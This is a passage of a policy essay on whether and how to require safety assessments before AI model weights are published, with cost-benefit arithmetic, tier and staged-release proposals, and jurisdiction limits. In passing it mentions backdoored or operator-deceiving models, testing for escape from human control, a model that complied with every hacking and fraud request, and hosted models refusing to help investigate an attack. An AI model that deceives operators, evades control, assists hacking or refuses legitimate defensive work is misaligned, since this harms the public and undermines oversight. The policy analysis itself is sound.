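The same assessment of the same model is well worth its cost in only one of the two cases. The break-even probability of a flaw is the cost of the assessment divided by the harm it would prevent if the model had a flaw. Without recall, this is 2.5 ÷ (0.6 × 1,000), or about 0.4 per cent.

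Nobody knows the true probability of a serious flaw, but the decision does not require an exact figure. At any probability between about 0.4 and 8.3 per cent, assessment is worthwhile for the model that cannot be recalled but not for the one that can. The assessment need not be very good, which matters because tests of AI models miss many flaws. At a 2 per cent flaw rate, an assessment that caught one flaw in eight would still be worthwhile if recall were impossible. If recall were possible, even a perfect assessment would save only 1 unit.

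Suppose a government requires no assessments until the first serious accident. At a 2 per cent flaw rate, the first flawed model is on average the fiftieth release. Waiting saves 50 × 2.5 = 125 units of assessment costs but allows an expected 50 × 12 = 600 units of harm that assessments would have prevented. Requiring assessments after the accident does not make up the difference, because the government could have required them from the start.

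The example favours recall by assuming that the provider notices the problem quickly. If a recallable model did more than about 208 units of harm before its provider withdrew it, assessment would be worthwhile for that model too. OpenAI took about two months to find the Australian breach, so a hosted model does not always belong in the second column.

The example also ignores false alarms, an omission that opponents of early rules would attack. Suppose assessors wrongly stop one sound model in ten. Since 98 per cent of models are sound, they would wrongly stop 9.8 per cent of all releases. The gain of 9.5 units then disappears if society loses about 97 units or more from each mistaken refusal. Whether a sound open-weight model is worth that much depends on what people would have done with it, and on whether a refusal is final or lasts only until there is a better test.

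### Does only the added risk count?

Many defenders of open weights argue that a regulator should count only the risk that a release adds beyond what people can already do with other models, search engines and textbooks. In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the US Commerce Department, took this approach to open-weight models. According to Toh and Jain, it concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restrictions, and advised the government to build the capacity to monitor the models and act if their abilities grew.

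The principle is right. If a comparable model would appear in a few months anyway, a release today is responsible only for the harm done in those months. In the worked example, assessment costs 2.5 units and prevents 12 if none of the harm would have happened otherwise, so it is worthwhile only if that is true of at least 21 per cent of the harm. A developer whose rivals are close behind might find that its share is lower and feel justified in skipping the assessment.

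But its rivals can reason the same way. If four developers with similar models all do so, the public gets the dangerous ability with no assessment. Assessing all four models would cost 10 units and still prevent 12, provided the tests that catch the problem in one model catch it in the others. No single developer has a reason to go first, but a rule that covers all of them solves the problem.

The argument also suits some dangers better than others. Models share the skill of breaking into computers, so a regulator can compare a new model with those already available. But a hidden backdoor or a tendency to deceive operators may be unique to one model, and a regulator cannot tell from other models whether a new one has it.

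### The dispute over banning open weights

In July 2026, the release of Kimi K3 turned these arguments into a public dispute. American officials discussed restricting Chinese models, and nearly 200 start-ups wrote to ask the administration not to, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank. Suhail Doshi of the start-up Particle predicted that hundreds of companies would "instantly die".

On 24 July, 25 companies and organisations published a second letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories concede that developers lose control of published weights. They argue that restrictions would still do more harm than good, because open models let more researchers find flaws, prevent a few companies from controlling the technology, and give defenders tools as strong as the attackers'. According to Fortune (2026), Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote that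 the world needs both closed and open models at the frontier.

It is plausible that open-weight models help competition, but the benefit is hard to measure. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of what these models contribute to the economy, and could only infer a benefit from research on open-source software and open science. Start-ups provide stronger evidence, since they are choosing these models and say they cannot afford the alternatives. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, adds that safety rules could protect the largest companies from smaller rivals, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026).

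Open models can help defenders. Hugging Face, for example, used GLM-5.2 to investigate the July attack after hosted models refused to help. Stout (2026) also argues in *Open Models, Closed Minds* that a $200-a-month subscription cannot protect billions of devices, whereas a free model running locally might check them for suspicious activity at an affordable price. This argument works for software because defenders can copy a repair almost as easily as attackers can copy an attack.

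The letter's claim about defenders does not hold for biology. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in a July statement on the company's website that a capable model might help somebody quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials. Developing, making and distributing a defence would take years even in the best case, and more access to the same model would not close that gap.

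Amodei also denied that Anthropic had ever called for a ban on open-weight models, and described those without dangerous capabilities as a public good. Banning American businesses from using open-weight models would not stop criminals or hostile governments from using them. Amodei called for mandatory testing of every sufficiently capable model, whether open or closed, as well as tighter controls on chips and action against companies that copy American models by training on their output. *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* argues that this last measure would let Washington exclude Anthropic's main Chinese competitors on unproven accusations.

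Companies on both sides of this dispute have a commercial interest in it. Nvidia makes chips used to run open models, and Anthropic sells access to closed ones. Axios reported on 22 July that OpenAI shared Anthropic's scepticism about open models. Within days OpenAI and Google had signed the letter, but Anthropic had not (Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026)).

Both camps oppose a blanket ban, so their remaining disagreement is about timing. The letter's signatories call for "protections tied to real and demonstrated harms" and warn against premature restrictions. Amodei wants testers to measure the danger before publication. The two positions would be close if a laboratory test could count as a demonstration, and the signatories do welcome rigorous evaluation. If only harm to an actual victim counts, they are asking governments to wait for an accident involving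 models that they admit nobody can recall.

### Tiers, stages and market access

Several proposals try to keep most models open while holding back the most dangerous ones. Özcan and colleagues would let developers publish weights only when they have credible evidence that they can control the risks, and would require more evidence for more capable models. They point out that "open-weight" covers very different models. Among the ten most downloaded text models on Hugging Face in July 2025, some were about 400 times larger than others.

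Toh and Jain sort models into three tiers:

- **Learning:** models of limited ability for teaching and general use, which anyone may download.
- **Exploration:** stronger models for research and business. Users may have to register, prove who they are and accept monitoring as capability rises, and developers may publish weights only at the lower end.
- **Frontier:** the most capable models, which vetted organisations use through a provider and nobody may download publicly.

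Regulators would look at a model's general capability, its ability to act unsupervised, its field of use, and its purpose and safety record. The most worrying of these four factors would decide the tier, so a developer could not avoid the frontier tier by labelling a powerful model as educational. Toh and Jain want an independent body to set the criteria.

In the worked example, a tier system directs assessment to the models where it is most useful. But the most capable models keep improving, and published weights cannot be recalled. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which anyone can download, performs about as well at attacking networks as a model that Anthropic restricted to selected customers in June. A regulator who had put Anthropic's model in the top tier would have seen a similar ability appear outside the tier system within months.

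Staged release applies the same caution to one model over time. Z.ai's sequence of vetted testers, hosted access and then publication puts Arrow and Fisher's advice into practice, because the developer can learn from the first two stages and still decide not to publish. This works only if those stages last long enough for problems to surface and the developer is willing to cancel publication, and commercial pressure makes both less likely.

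A third approach is to allow models into a market only if they pass tests. *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes that American and foreign models be tested for hacking, biological weapons and escape from human control before companies can offer them in the United States. Officials could withdraw a model from the market if later testing found a flaw. The article adds that China could hardly object, because it already screens models before release.

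Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* proposes a slower sequence. The government would test Chinese models and publish the results, turn the tests into standards that cloud companies adopt voluntarily, and then restrict models that fail. The restrictions would apply to the companies that host models. The Commerce Department used a comparable power in 2024 to prohibit the Russian company Kaspersky's software. The article estimates that a well-equipped American testing centre would cost $60 million a year.

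That article also urges Washington to weaken China's AI industry, but its evidence on safeguards is still worth attention. A DeepSeek model complied with every request that American government testers made for help with hacking and online fraud, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them. The article also describes a failure that better tests would not have fixed. The testers evaluated DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but Commerce Department officials did not publish the results for months.

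### One country's rule does not bind foreign publishers

A government's rules on publishing weights bind only publishers under its jurisdiction. Stout argues that export controls work best, if at all, on bulky equipment such as the refrigerators that quantum computers need, whereas weights cost almost nothing to copy. There are also legal obstacles. Putting a company on the Entity List limits what Americans may send to it but does not stop them from downloading its model. A ban under the president's emergency economic powers would face the exemption for informational materials that courts relied on when they blocked parts of the 2020 restrictions on TikTok. Stout recommends that governments focus on companies that sell access to models, because those companies can see what their customers do.

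This objection is strong against a ban but weaker against conditions on market access. Moonshot requires large hosts of Kimi K3 to sign separate agreements, which suggests that it expects to earn money from them. A developer that expects income from American customers has a reason to pass an American test before publication, since it cannot correct the weights afterwards, but a developer that does not care about those customers has no such reason. Amodei's point about bans also applies here, because somebody planning an attack will not check whether a model has market approval.

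A rule in one country also prevents less harm when equivalent models are available from another. Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so an American rule requiring assessment before publication would mainly cover models that add little to the risk from those already available. It would matter more if an American company decided to publish one of its best models.

Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to be effective, and so would have to include China. In the 1980s, an agreement between Washington and Moscow would have covered every reactor in orbit, and even that took years. Amodei thinks limited cooperation is possible on AI and biological weapons because it also serves China's interests. *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* suggests a neutral international testing agency whose results all governments would accept.

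There is also a legal argument against waiting. According to *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), human rights law requires states to address threats to life that arise on their territory, even when the victims live elsewhere. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights has applied this reasoning to environmental damage. If courts extended it to AI, a government that knew of a serious danger could not lawfully wait for the first deaths abroad before regulating its own publishers. No court has extended it to AI, and China and the United States do not accept the Inter-American Court's jurisdiction. Self-interest may be more likely to make governments act, because a virus made with the help of a Chinese model could spread in China as easily as anywhere else.
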